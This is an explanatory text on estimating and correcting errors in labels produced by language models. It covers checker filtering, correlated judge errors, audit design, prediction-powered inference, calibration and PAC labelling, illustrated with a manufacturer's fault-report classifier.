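Yi and colleagues then tested whether more complex models behave the same way. They trained an image generator on only 500 pictures of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset. The checker was a second model, trained to distinguish real digits from generated ones using all 60,000 real training images. In each round, the generator produced new digits, the checker selected the 10% of images of each digit that it rated most realistic, and the generator trained on those.

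The researchers measured quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares generated images with real ones and is lower for better images. After 40 rounds, the best generator scored 21.17, close to the 17.56 of a generator trained directly on all 60,000 images. Without filtering, the images became much worse. The generator was trained on only 500 real images, but the checker was trained on 60,000, and its choices passed on some of what it had learned. Checkers trained on fewer real images improved the generator less, and with some of them the generator eventually got worse.

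A different measure, which estimates how well the generator accounts for real digits it has not seen, showed the predicted reversal. Lower is again better. The score improved for the first 10 to 15 rounds and then worsened, reaching about 111 after 50 rounds, compared with 92.12 for a generator trained on all the real images. FID kept improving during those later rounds. The two measures disagreed because the checker favored realistic digits but had no way to preserve variety.

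The second test used SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, to summarise news articles from the XSUM dataset. The researchers first trained it on 12.5% of the human-written summaries. In each of 15 rounds, it summarised the training articles, and a program kept the 12.5% of its summaries that shared the most words with the human ones. The model's score on new articles rose in the early rounds and then levelled off. Without filtering, the score fluctuated around its starting value. This supports the theory's account of early gains, but the checker used a human summary of every article, which a company using machine labels to save human work would not have.

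### Human checkers and related models

If the checker is a person, repeated filtering can pass on knowledge that the labelling model lacks, but also the person's mistakes. Suppose one of the manufacturer's reviewers thinks a burning smell is normal for a new toaster and rejects every "fault" label on messages that mention the smell. The reviewer never states this rule, but the classifier can learn it from the labels that remain. If the classifier then labels the next batch and the same reviewer checks it, the rule becomes harder to remove, so a reviewer's bias matters more in repeated filtering than in a single check.

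A checker closely related to the labelling model can remove one-off errors but may accept mistakes that both models tend to make. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they choose the same wrong answer more often than by chance. This was more common among models from the same developer and among more accurate models. Two related Llama models gave the same answer in 97% of the cases where both were wrong.

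When a checker shares the generator's mistakes, filtering can make the remaining errors more systematic. Suppose 500 of the manufacturer's 1,980 wrong "fault" labels are on messages about smoky flavour, and a related checker accepts 450 of them. If it accepts only 144 of the other 1,480, ψ is still 30%, but messages about smoky flavour account for 76% of the remaining wrong "fault" labels, up from 25% before filtering.

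Using a checker from another model family usually helps. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studied 37 models on nine sets of problems and measured how much more accurate the accepted answers were than all the answers together. The gain was smallest when a model checked its own answers and usually largest when the checker came from a different family. Models that were better at solving the problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or other models in their family.

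More checkers of the same kind add little information. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated that the correlation between votes in panels made up of a single kind of model was at least 0.94 for Qwen3 and about 0.7 for MiniMax. By a standard formula for averaging correlated votes, five Qwen3 votes carry about as much information as 1.0 independent votes, and five MiniMax votes about as much as 1.3.

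Even checkers from different companies are not fully independent. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with Claude models on 46 difficult science questions and found signs that they shared some confident mistakes. All four models got the same six questions wrong. The sample is small, but the result is a reason not to treat agreement between two companies' models as proof that a label is right.

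The advice to use an unrelated or stronger checker has exceptions. Feng and colleagues had a Llama 2 model write news summaries, then compared ways of choosing which ones to train on. Llama 3 wrote better summaries than Llama 2, but training on its selections worked about as well as training on a random selection. Training on the summaries to which Llama 2 itself gave the highest probability worked better, perhaps because they were easier to learn from. A version of p* adapted to summaries and calculated from human-written ones had correctly ranked Llama 2 above Llama 3 as a selector.

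## Estimating and correcting label errors with a random audit

The manufacturer's staff can check 1,000 of the 100,000 messages, and how much they learn depends on which messages they choose.

### Checking 1,000 messages at random

In a simple random audit, every message has the same chance of selection. Staff label the selected messages, and the manufacturer compares their labels with the machine labels. A typical result would be:

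| | Labelled "fault" | Labelled "no fault" |
|---|---|---|
| **Truly a fault** | 10 | 0 |
| **Truly no fault** | 20 | 970 |

Twenty of the 1,000 labels are wrong, so the estimated error rate is 2%. The 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.02 × 0.98 / 1,000) = 0.9 percentage points

The true rate therefore probably lies between 1.1% and 2.9%. The size of the dataset hardly affects this margin, so 1,000 checks would give almost the same margin for ten million messages. Halving the margin would take four times as many checks.

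The audit is much less informative about safety faults, because it contains only about ten of them. All ten are labeled correctly here, but a model with a sensitivity of 74% would also label all ten correctly about 5% of the time. The precision estimate is 33%, with a margin of error as wide as 17 points because it is based on 30 messages.

### Checking the marked messages separately

A *stratified audit* divides the items into groups and takes a random sample from each. The manufacturer could check 500 of the 2,960 messages that the model marked as faults and 500 of the 97,040 that it did not. About 335 of the 500 marked messages would be harmless, which gives a precision of 33%, now with a margin of error of only about 4 points.

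The manufacturer must weight each sample by the size of its group. If it pooled the samples, it would find 335 errors in 1,000 checks and conclude that a third of all labels were wrong. The weighted error rate is 2.96% × 67% + 97.04% × 0% = 2%.

The other 500 checks reveal little about missed faults. Only one unmarked message in about 4,850 reports a fault, so nine times out of ten the sample would contain none. If n random checks find no errors, the *rule of three* puts the 95% upper limit on the error rate at about 3/n, because at that rate the chance of finding none is (1 − 3/n)ⁿ, or about 5%.

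For 500 checks the limit is 0.6%, or 582 missed faults, so the model's sensitivity could be from 63% to 100%. Even if staff spent all 1,000 checks on unmarked messages and found nothing, there could still be up to 291 missed faults. To find missed faults with fewer checks, staff need some idea of which messages contain them, which is one reason to focus audits on items the model is uncertain about.

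### Errors that occur in clusters

Suppose 100 of the wrong "fault" labels are on messages that quote the fire warning in a heater's manual. A simple random audit of 1,000 messages has a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of including none of them and a 37% chance of including exactly one, which staff could easily dismiss as an isolated slip. Staff would need to check about 3,000 messages to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

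The stratified audit would do much better in this case. Its 500 marked messages would include about 17 from the cluster, enough for staff to notice the pattern. Stratifying by product can also help, but each extra group leaves fewer checks for the others. With 20 product lines and 50 checks per line, a line with no errors in its sample could still have an error rate of 6%.

### What a holdout set adds

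An audit covers one batch of labels, so its results may not apply after the prompt or labelling model changes. A holdout set lets developers compare prompts and labelling models on the same items. They can also use it to test the trained classifier, whose mistakes may differ from the errors in its training labels.

Fang and colleagues advise building this set with a balance of labels and enough items from each subgroup the researchers plan to study. They also recommend deciding in advance how much agreement with the reference labels is enough for the intended use. Otherwise, developers may keep adjusting the prompt until the score looks good.

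With 500 fault reports and 500 harmless messages, the manufacturer could measure sensitivity and specificity to within about 1.2 points each. Precision measured on this balanced set would be misleading, because only about 1% of the messages the manufacturer receives are fault reports. Staff would have to read about 50,000 random messages to find 500 fault reports, so they would probably take them from old complaint files instead. If the old complaints describe faults more plainly than new messages do, the measured sensitivity will be too high.

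### How reuse and leakage spoil a holdout set

When many prompts are scored on the same items and the best one is chosen, its score will tend to overstate its accuracy. If twenty prompts are each 90% accurate and make independent errors on 200 items, the best score will average about 94%. Prompts for the same model tend to share errors, so the overstatement would usually be smaller.

Holdout items can also leak into prompts. In the news-bias experiment by Horych and colleagues, each prompt included human-labelled sentences similar to the one being labelled. If a developer drew these examples from a collection that included the holdout set, the prompt for a holdout item could contain that item's human label. Items from a public dataset may also have been in the model's original training data.

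Training a model on the audited items causes a related problem, which *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) calls "double-dipping". A model makes unusually small errors on items it has learned from, so an audit of those items makes its labels look more accurate than they are and the margins of error too narrow. When developers must use the same few human labels for both training and auditing, they can use the method in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023), which trains several models, each on part of the human-labelled data, and measures each model's errors on the rest.

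### Preference leakage

A holdout set also loses its independence if its reference labels come from a model related to the one under test. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in models that judge written answers. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, then trained a copy of the small model Mistral-7B on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the trained copies against one another.

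The researchers compared each student's win rate when its own teacher was the judge with its average win rate across two judges. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the win rate with the teacher as judge was on average 23.6% higher. Each student would show this gap if it won 62% of the comparisons judged by its own teacher and 38% of those judged by the other model. The gap was 16.4% for Llama and Gemini but almost zero for GPT-4o and Llama.

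The bias weakened as the judge and the teacher became less closely related:

| Relationship between judge and teacher | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher trained on the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Related version, such as GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o | 8.9% |
| More distant version, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o | 2.8% |

The score was only 5.2% when the students learned from the teacher's preferences between answers, which is closer to ordinary machine labelling than learning from its text. Questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics problems, also showed less bias than subjective ones.

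The judges disagreed, but these scores can't show which of them was right. In a separate test with human-labelled comparisons, GPT-4 wrongly preferred its students' answers 17.8 percentage points more often than it wrongly rejected them. An adjustment based on held-out data cut the difference to 7.3 points. The judges recognised their own students' answers only about as often as expected by chance, so developers can't rely on them to notice the problem.

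Fang and colleagues accept reference labels drafted by a strong model if people then verify them. They advise choosing a different model from the one under test, because a model tested against labels it drafted might have its own mistakes counted as correct answers.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Once the manufacturer has estimated the error rates, it can correct its count of safety faults. The labelling model marked 2.96% of messages. That share combines the real faults it found with its false alarms:

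marked share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true share = (marked share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the manufacturer, this is (0.0296 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.98 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0096 / 0.96, or exactly 1%.

But the manufacturer has only estimates of sensitivity and specificity, and when faults are rare, a small error in specificity has a large effect on the corrected share. The corrected share would be 0.5% if the audit put specificity at 97.5%, and 1.5% if it put specificity at 98.5%.

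### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI), which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced, corrects the count without estimating sensitivity or specificity:

estimate = average machine label + average of (human label − machine label) in the audit

Count "fault" as 1 and "no fault" as 0, and subtract the model's label from the auditor's label for each message. The difference is −1 for each of the 20 false alarms in the typical random audit and 0 for every other message. The average difference is −2%, so the estimate is 2.96% − 2% = 0.96%. Over many random audits, the estimates would average 1%. This holds however bad the labelling model is, though a poor model makes the estimate less precise.

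The manufacturer could also ignore the machine labels and use the share of faults among the 1,000 messages its staff checked, which is 1%. Variance formulas from Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, make it possible to compare the methods. The table shows the results for the manufacturer's random audit:

| Method | 95% margin for the share of faults |
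|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±0.62 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±0.91 points |
| PPI | ±0.87 points |
| PPI++ | ±0.51 points |

Both Rogan–Gladen and basic PPI give less precise estimates here than the human labels alone. The audit contains about ten faults but twenty labelling errors, so the size of the correction is more uncertain than the number of faults.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) works out when the Rogan–Gladen correction improves on human labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are both 98% and machine labels are unlimited, the correction helps only if the true share is between about 2.2% and 97.8%. The paper also tests seven models at predicting which of two chatbot answers people preferred. None was accurate enough to make the corrected estimate more precise than human labels alone, although GPT-4.1 mini was accurate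 enough on another benchmark.

*PPI++* (2023) describes a version that adjusts how much the machine labels count:

estimate = human average in the audit + λ × (machine average outside the audit − machine average in the audit)

If λ is 0, the formula uses only human labels, and if λ is 1, it is basic PPI. The best value for the manufacturer is about 0.33, because only a third of the model's "fault" labels are right. In the typical audit, the model marked 3% of the messages as faults, so the estimate is 1% + 0.33 × (2.96% − 3%) = 0.99%.

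The tuned method is essentially never worse than using human labels alone. Chen and colleagues proved that it reaches the best precision possible in large samples when labels have two values. The gain is modest in this example, where the 99,000 unaudited machine labels improve the estimate about as much as 460 extra human checks would.

### When corrections fail

PPI requires the audited items to be a random sample of the dataset. Song and colleagues found that every method they tested, including using human labels alone, is biased if an item's chance of having a human label depends on the unknown answer. That could happen if staff checked mostly the messages that looked dangerous.

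A balanced holdout set also biases PPI. If the set had 500 fault reports and 500 harmless messages, and the model mislabeled 2% of each, it would miss ten faults and raise ten false alarms. These errors cancel, so PPI would leave the estimate at 2.96%. Rogan–Gladen would give the correct rate, 1%, because it uses sensitivity and specificity, which don't depend on how common faults are. Lee and colleagues recommend it for this reason when the two sets have different base rates.

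Applying the same Rogan–Gladen correction to every product fails if the model's error rates differ between products. Suppose 1% of barbecue messages and 1% of heater messages report a fault, and the model's sensitivity is 98% for both. Its specificity is 90% for barbecues but 99% for heaters, so it marks 10.9% of barbecue messages and 2% of heater messages as reporting a fault. If the manufacturer corrects both figures using the overall specificity of 98%, it will estimate that 9.3% of barbecue messages and almost no heater messages report a fault.

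Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar reversal in real data. Two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered biology questions, and a third model judged whether the answers were right. The judge's sensitivity plus its specificity, minus 1, was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers but 0.38 for Qwen's. This number is the denominator of the Rogan–Gladen formula, so a small value magnifies any mistake. Correcting both scores with one set of error rates produced a confident but wrong ranking of the two models. Fiedler recommends measuring the error rates separately for each model, which takes more human labour than sharing them.

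The formula can also give impossible results. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used it to estimate how often points from different reviews of the same scientific paper were similar. The classifier had wrongly marked 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs as similar, a false positive rate of 3.2%. Whenever the classifier marked less than 3.2% of pairs as similar, the formula gave a negative share, which the researchers set to zero. Because the 3.2% was based on only three errors, the actual rate could have been between about 1% and 9%.

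A model that misses most errors is even harder to correct for. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a model that checked conversations with automated transaction agents and found about a fifth of the known kinds of defect. If such a checker flags one conversation in ten as defective, the true share could be from 29% to 56%, depending on the checker's error rates. If it flags none, as the model in the study did on one set of conversations, the correction can't recover the true share.

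### Corrections for unequal sampling

*Design-based supervised learning* (DSL) lets people check some kinds of item more often than others, as long as they know each item's chance of selection. It gives every audited item a corrected value:

corrected value = prediction + (human label − prediction) / chance of selection

Unaudited items keep their predictions. In the stratified audit, each marked message has a 500 in 2,960 chance of selection, so each one audited represents 2,960 / 500 = 5.9 marked messages. If the machine label serves as the prediction, each false alarm that staff find lowers the estimated number of faults by 5.9. Finding 335 false alarms lowers the estimate from 2,960 to about 980. Each missed fault found among the unmarked messages would add 97,040 / 500 = 194.

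The usual formula gives this audit a margin of about 0.17 points for the share of faults, much smaller than any from the simple random audit. That margin is too optimistic because it relies on a group in which staff will probably find no faults. If they find none, by the rule of three the group could still contain up to 582 missed faults.

DSL usually replaces the raw machine label with a prediction from a second model. Researchers train this model on the audited items to predict the human label from the machine label and other facts, such as the product. DSL is mainly meant for studying relationships, such as whether one product has more faults than another.

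*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) tested DSL on 18 text-classification tasks and found that its estimates had low bias and margins of error of about the right width. But the method needs the whole collection of texts from the start, depends on accurate human labels, and does not suit applications where each document's label must be correct.

### Machine output as a clue

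A labelling model's output can be useful even when it is a poor substitute for the true label. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Augmented Inference of LLM-generated Data for Market Research*, give the example of a model that simulated individual shoppers. It predicted purchases 30% of the time, but the real shoppers bought 44%. A predicted "no" could still mean a purchase was less likely.

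One method treats the labelling model's output as one of several features for predicting the human label. A second model learns to make this prediction from the human-labelled items. The features can include the labelling model's written reasoning as well as its label. A correction like the one in design-based supervised learning (DSL) then removes the second model's average error. If people label a random sample, the resulting estimate is at least as precise in large samples as one from human labels alone or from prediction-powered inference (PPI).

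In a study of vaccine preferences, the language model predicted people's choices with only 54% accuracy, but the method halved the estimation error and cut the number of human labels needed by more than 75%. Byun, Gupta and colleagues extend the same idea to wholly generated texts in *Valid Inference with Imperfect Synthetic Data* (2025). They generate each text from a real one, so a statistical method can estimate how closely the two are related.

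Keeping the labelling model's probabilities also helps. *Beyond Hard Labels* (Wang and Li, 2026) compared probabilities with single labels from GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B on three datasets. With human correction, the probabilities reduced the error in all nine comparisons, by 3–21% with a PPI-style method and 0.6–4% with DSL. Without human correction, they helped in only five.

The results also show that correction can increase error. In a dataset of protest events, the uncorrected estimates from all three models had smaller errors than the corrected ones. The machine labels were good enough that the uncertainty added by correcting them with 450 human labels outweighed the bias removed.

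### Correcting the estimate does not correct the labels

All these methods correct a total, an average or a relationship. After the correction, the manufacturer knows that about 1,000 messages report a fault, but its training set still contains 2,960 "fault" labels, of which 1,980 are wrong. The random audit identified only 20 of these errors. Even if the manufacturer corrects those 20, a classifier trained on the set will learn from the other 1,960.

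Staff could instead use their 1,000 checks to correct labels. Checking that many of the messages marked "fault" would remove about 670 false alarms and raise the precision of the "fault" labels from 33% to 43%. Checking all 2,960 would remove every false alarm but leave the 20 missed faults uncorrected.

An audit that exposes a systematic error can indirectly improve many labels. After finding several false alarms about the heater manual, for example, the manufacturer could add a sentence to the prompt and relabel the messages. It would then need a fresh sample to measure the new error rate, because it had already used the old sample to improve the prompt. If the errors are random, the manufacturer can use the error rate from the audit to adjust the classifier's threshold.

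### The "LLM hacking" study

Researchers often use labels to test claims, such as whether British Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested how often machine labels lead to the wrong conclusion. The paper uses "LLM hacking" to mean reaching a false result through the choice of model, prompt or settings, whether by accident or on purpose.

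One study collected 37 labelling tasks from published social science research and had 18 models label the texts with several prompts each, producing 13 million labels. It then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each comparing how common a label was in two groups of texts. It ran each test once with human labels and once with machine labels, and counted the conclusion as wrong if the machine labels produced a false difference, missed a real one or reversed its direction.

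The table shows results for the best and worst models. The first row covers hypotheses where the human labels showed no statistically significant difference, and the next two rows cover hypotheses where they showed one. The overall figure weights both kinds equally.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Found a false difference | 26% | 26% |
| Missed a real difference | 32% | 59% |
| Reversed a real difference | 4% | 16% |
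| **Wrong conclusions overall** | 31% | 50% |

The weakest models' labels were barely better than labels chosen at random, which led to wrong conclusions 53% of the time. Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion, the estimated size of the difference was off by 41% on average.

Even accurate labels could lead to wrong conclusions. On one task, some labels with an F1 score of 0.96 did so 16% of the time. A few errors can create a false difference if most of them fall in one group, as with the barbecues and heaters. Results close to the threshold for statistical significance were the least reliable.

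It was easy to manipulate the results deliberately by choosing the model and prompt. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. Where there was a real difference, at least one combination hid it for 98% of the hypotheses, and at least one reversed it for 68%. Even among the seven best models, at least one combination produced a false difference for 70% of the hypotheses with no real difference.

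### Human labels and the cost of correction

Baumann and colleagues also compared 21 ways of using human labels to prevent these errors. Tests based on 100 human labels alone found false differences about 10% of the time. Adding uncorrected machine labels raised the rate to 30–40%.

However, a test on 100 items rarely finds a significant difference, whether or not a real one exists. Random labels also produced few false differences, only 8%, but they missed 93% of the real ones. A low rate of false findings therefore does not show that a method works well.

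Statistical corrections involved the same trade-off. DSL reduced false findings, and a related method that directs human checks to likely errors reduced the rate of false findings to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels. But the corrected tests missed real differences more often, by up to 60 percentage points, than tests that mixed human and machine labels without correction. On average, using 1,000 human labels alone worked best and led to wrong conclusions about 20% of the time.

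Wang and Li reached a more favourable conclusion about correction. In their experiments, DSL with probabilities was more accurate than human labels alone in all nine comparisons. They used newer models and measured the size of the error, whereas Baumann and colleagues counted how often a result crossed a threshold. A small improvement in precision can leave most results on the same side of the threshold.

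The exact rates in the hacking study may not apply elsewhere. The researchers discarded texts that human annotators disagreed on, and about half the hypotheses compared texts with and without a chosen keyword instead of groups from the original data. Newer models would probably do better than GPT-4o, but they can still make errors that affect one group more than another.

### Committing to a model that does not exist yet

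Researchers can discourage deliberate manipulation by *preregistering* a study, or publishing the planned analysis before they collect the data. This gives little protection when the labelling model already exists, because researchers can secretly try many prompts before preregistering. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) suggest preregistering the prompt and settings, then running the analysis on the first suitable model released afterwards.

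They tested the idea on two questions whose answers they knew. One was how many peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, presumably none. The other was whether people ate fewer calories on the second of two ordinary days, which should be true about half the time. They tried 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models. When a combination produced a false result on one model, it did not produce one on the next model 74% of the time for the reviews and 73% for the diets.

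In March 2026 they preregistered their own experiment and waited for the next eligible model, Grok 4.20. Six of the seven combinations that had produced a false result on the previous model failed on Grok 4.20.

The diet result may exaggerate the benefit because the researchers counted a false result whenever the model chose the second day in at least 53 of 100 comparisons, although only 59 or more would have been statistically significant. Some of those false results may have been due to chance and would probably have disappeared in any repeat. The method also doesn't remove accidental errors that the next model shares, so researchers would still need human labels to detect them.

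## Using model confidence to decide which labels people check

Most of the labels checked in a random audit are right. The manufacturer's staff would read 1,000 messages to find about 20 errors. If the labelling model's confidence were lower for wrong labels, staff could find more errors with the same number of checks by starting with the lowest-confidence labels.

### Where confidence scores come from

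A model writes text by assigning a probability to every possible next token. If the permitted labels are options A, B and C, a developer can use the *token probabilities* of those three letters as confidence scores. Many companies don't provide these probabilities. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, tested 19 models through online services, and none returned usable token probabilities. The probabilities are also often close to 100% whether the answer is right or wrong. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) attributes this to training, which teaches models to predict the next token rather than to judge whether a finished answer is correct.

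Developers can instead ask the model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. This works with most models, though DeepSeek V3.2 gave no estimate for 55% of the items in Ibrahim and Zaki's test. Developers can also measure *self-consistency* by having the model label the same item several times with some randomness and checking how often the answers agree. Agreement among different models can also serve as a confidence score. Typed decision models such as Jev return a probability for every permitted label.

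According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities but poorly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse. Studies disagree about which is better, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) found that the result can depend on how researchers compare them, even when the answers are the same.

Confidence scores can also reflect how much people agree. Wang and Li looked at news sentences that five people had labelled. When a model labelled a sentence as factual or as opinion, a higher probability generally meant that more of the five people agreed. This was not true of sentences it labelled as mixed.

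### Measuring calibration

To measure calibration, developers sort human-checked labels into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of each bin:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of labels in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a model gives 800 labels a confidence of 95% and another 200 a confidence of 80%. If 95% of the first group and 60% of the second are right, the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.04.

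A low ECE doesn't guarantee that the scores will help staff find errors. If the manufacturer's model gave every label a confidence of 98%, its ECE would be zero, because 98% of its labels are right. But staff would have no reason to check one message before another. The average would also hide the much lower accuracy of the "fault" labels, only 33% of which are right.

A second measure, the *AUROC*, shows how well confidence ranks correct labels above wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct label has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, and the manufacturer's identical scores would give 0.5, the same as chance.

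Ibrahim and Zaki measured calibration on 15 text-labelling tasks from social science. The median expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.066 for the stated confidence of Claude Opus 5, 0.157 for Jev's probabilities and 0.333 for the stated confidence of GPT-5.6 Luna. Calibration on one task was a poor guide to calibration on another. On a task about empathy in online support conversations, Jev gave 78% of the items a confidence of at least 90%, but only 38% of those labels were right, about the same as its accuracy on the whole task. On a task about features of Indian English, Jev's ECE was 0.063, the lowest of the 22 models compared, although the researchers had expected its calibration to be poor. They recommend checking confidence scores against a small human-labelled set for each new task.

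Low-confidence items can also go to a stronger model instead of a person. Ibrahim and Zaki kept Jev's labels above 80% confidence and sent the rest to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Median accuracy was 67.4%, compared with 67.8% for Gemini alone, and the combination cost 56% as much as Gemini alone.

### Repairing calibration

*Platt scaling* corrects confidence scores with a formula fitted to human-labelled items. It converts each score c into log-odds, multiplies by a positive number a, adds a number b, and converts the result back into a probability:

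log-odds of new score = a × log[c / (1 − c)] + b

A simpler version, *temperature scaling*, only multiplies the score. Neither method changes the order of the labels, because a higher original score always gives a higher new one. A developer who can check only the 1,000 least confident labels would therefore check the same 1,000 using the original or the adjusted scores.

In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, Grimbly (2026) tested seven open models on exam questions in English and 16 African languages. Platt scaling cut the expected calibration error of their token probabilities in the African languages from 0.43 to about 0.05. Grimbly then measured what share of the questions a model could answer, starting with those it was most confident about, before its error rate exceeded its overall error rate in English. The average share was about 7.5% in the African languages, and Platt scaling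 did not raise it. It would have been about 51% if the same answers had been ranked perfectly, with every correct answer above every wrong one.

The ranking was much worse in the African languages, with an AUROC of 0.60 compared with 0.82 in English. Part of the gap may be because the questions were harder for the models in those languages, but Grimbly could not determine how much. Whatever the cause, a threshold that works for English messages may fail in another language.

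Correcting the uncertainties separately for each group can improve the ranking. Suppose the manufacturer's model gives every label an uncertainty of 2% but mislabels 10% of barbecue messages and 1% of heater messages. Correcting by product would raise the uncertainty to 10% for barbecue messages and lower it to 1% for heater messages, so staff would check the barbecue messages first.

*Multicalibration* extends this idea to groups that overlap, such as barbecue messages and messages in French. For each group and each range of scores, an algorithm compares the average uncertainty with the error rate in a human-labelled sample and adds the difference to the scores. Correcting one group's scores can change another's, so the algorithm repeats this until every difference is small. The algorithm can only correct groups that someone has defined, and each group needs enough human labels to estimate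 its error rate.

### Probably approximately correct labelling

Even with calibrated scores, a developer has to decide which labels are uncertain enough to check. Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025), in *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, developed a method, PAC labelling, that chooses the cutoff from data. The developer sets a maximum error rate for the finished dataset and an acceptable chance of exceeding it. With both set at 5%, the method works as follows:

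1. The model labels every item and gives each label an uncertainty score, such as 100% minus its stated confidence.
2. People label a random pilot sample.
3. For each possible cutoff, a program counts the wrong machine labels in the pilot sample with uncertainty at or below the cutoff. It divides this count by the size of the whole sample and calculates an upper bound on the true share.
4. The program finds the lowest uncertainty score at which the upper bound exceeds 5%.
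5. People label every item with that score or a higher one. The rest keep their machine labels, except for pilot items, which can take their human labels.

With a simple random pilot of m items, of which a share p are errors at or below the cutoff, an approximate 95% upper bound is:

upper bound = p + 1.645 × √[p(1 − p) / m]

For a pilot of 1,000 items, 39 errors give an upper bound of 4.9% and 40 errors give 5.02%. A program that goes through the pilot items from least to most uncertain therefore stops at the 40th error. People then label every item in the dataset that is at least as uncertain as the item with that error.

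### Why the guarantee holds

Raising the cutoff keeps more machine labels, so it can never reduce the number of errors in the finished dataset. There is therefore a critical score, the lowest one at which the true error rate would exceed 5%. If the program stops at or before this score, the machine labels it keeps are within the target.

The program can miss the target only if it goes past the critical score, which requires it to calculate an upper bound of 5% or less there when the true rate is higher. At any one score, a valid 95% upper bound is below the true rate at most 5% of the time, so the method misses its target at most 5% of the time. The bounds don't need to be stricter even if the program calculates thousands of them, because only an error at the critical score can cause it to miss the target.

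The guarantee holds regardless of the quality of the labelling model or its confidence scores, but people have to label more items if the scores are poor. The guarantee does depend on the human labels being right.

### Results at a 5% error target

Candès and colleagues tested the method on datasets that experts had already labelled. GPT-4o, released in 2024, labelled news articles by political bias, headlines by their stance on global warming, and texts as misinformation or not. An older image classifier, ResNet-152, labelled photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection. For comparison, the researchers tried two fixed cutoffs, with experts labelling every item whose uncertainty was at least 10% in one case and at least 5% in the other.

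The table shows the share of items that needed no expert label. For the fixed cutoffs, it also gives the final error rate.

| Dataset | Error with machine labels alone | Saved by PAC labelling | 10% cutoff, saved / error | 5% cutoff, saved / error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media bias | 38% | 14% | 18% / 3.0% | 8% / 1.1% |
| Climate stance | 25% | 28% | 63% / 10.1% | 25% / 0.8% |
| Misinformation | 19% | 18% | 50% / 7.1% | 3% / 0.1% |
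| ImageNet | 22% | 60% | 60% / 3.2% | 53% / 2.0% |

The 10% cutoff missed the target on two of the four datasets, while PAC labelling met it on all of them. The 5% cutoff was so strict on the misinformation dataset that it saved people almost no work. On ImageNet, the 10% cutoff did as well as PAC labelling without a pilot sample, but a developer could not have known that in advance.

Better confidence scores increased the savings. In one experiment, the researchers sorted news outlets into five groups by political leaning and corrected GPT-4o's scores for each group. The saving on media bias rose from 13.7% to 16.7%.

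Using two models together saved far more expert labels than using either alone. For media bias, GPT-4o alone saved 14% of the expert labels, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in 2025, saved 8%. The researchers then trained a *router* to choose between the two models for each article and to produce a new uncertainty score, which raised the saving to 42%. They trained the router to reduce the number of expert labels rather than to pick the more accurate model, because experts would still have to label every item if a model was always right but its uncertainty scores were high. Newer models make fewer mistakes, so they would probably save more, provided that their confidence scores rank labels at least as well.

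The 5% error target applies to the finished dataset, including the labels from people. If only 14% of the labels come from a model, more than a third of those could be wrong without the dataset's error rate exceeding 5%. Anyone who wants to use the machine labels separately needs a guarantee that covers those labels alone.

### A guarantee for accepted machine labels

*Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, October 2025) proposed Conformal Labeling, a method that accepts some machine labels and leaves the other items for people or a stronger model. It guarantees a limit on the expected error rate among the accepted labels.

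People first label a random *calibration set* to measure how often the model is wrong and how confident it is when it is wrong. Suppose they label 1,000 items and find 200 model errors. Another 10,000 items should then contain about 2,000 errors. If 10 of the 200 known errors have a confidence above a certain cutoff, then about 5% of the 2,000 errors, or 100, should be above it too. If 2,000 of the 10,000 labels are above the cutoff, their estimated error rate is 100 / 2,000 = 5%. The method accepts the largest group of confident labels whose estimated error rate is within the target, with small adjustments that make the guarantee exact.

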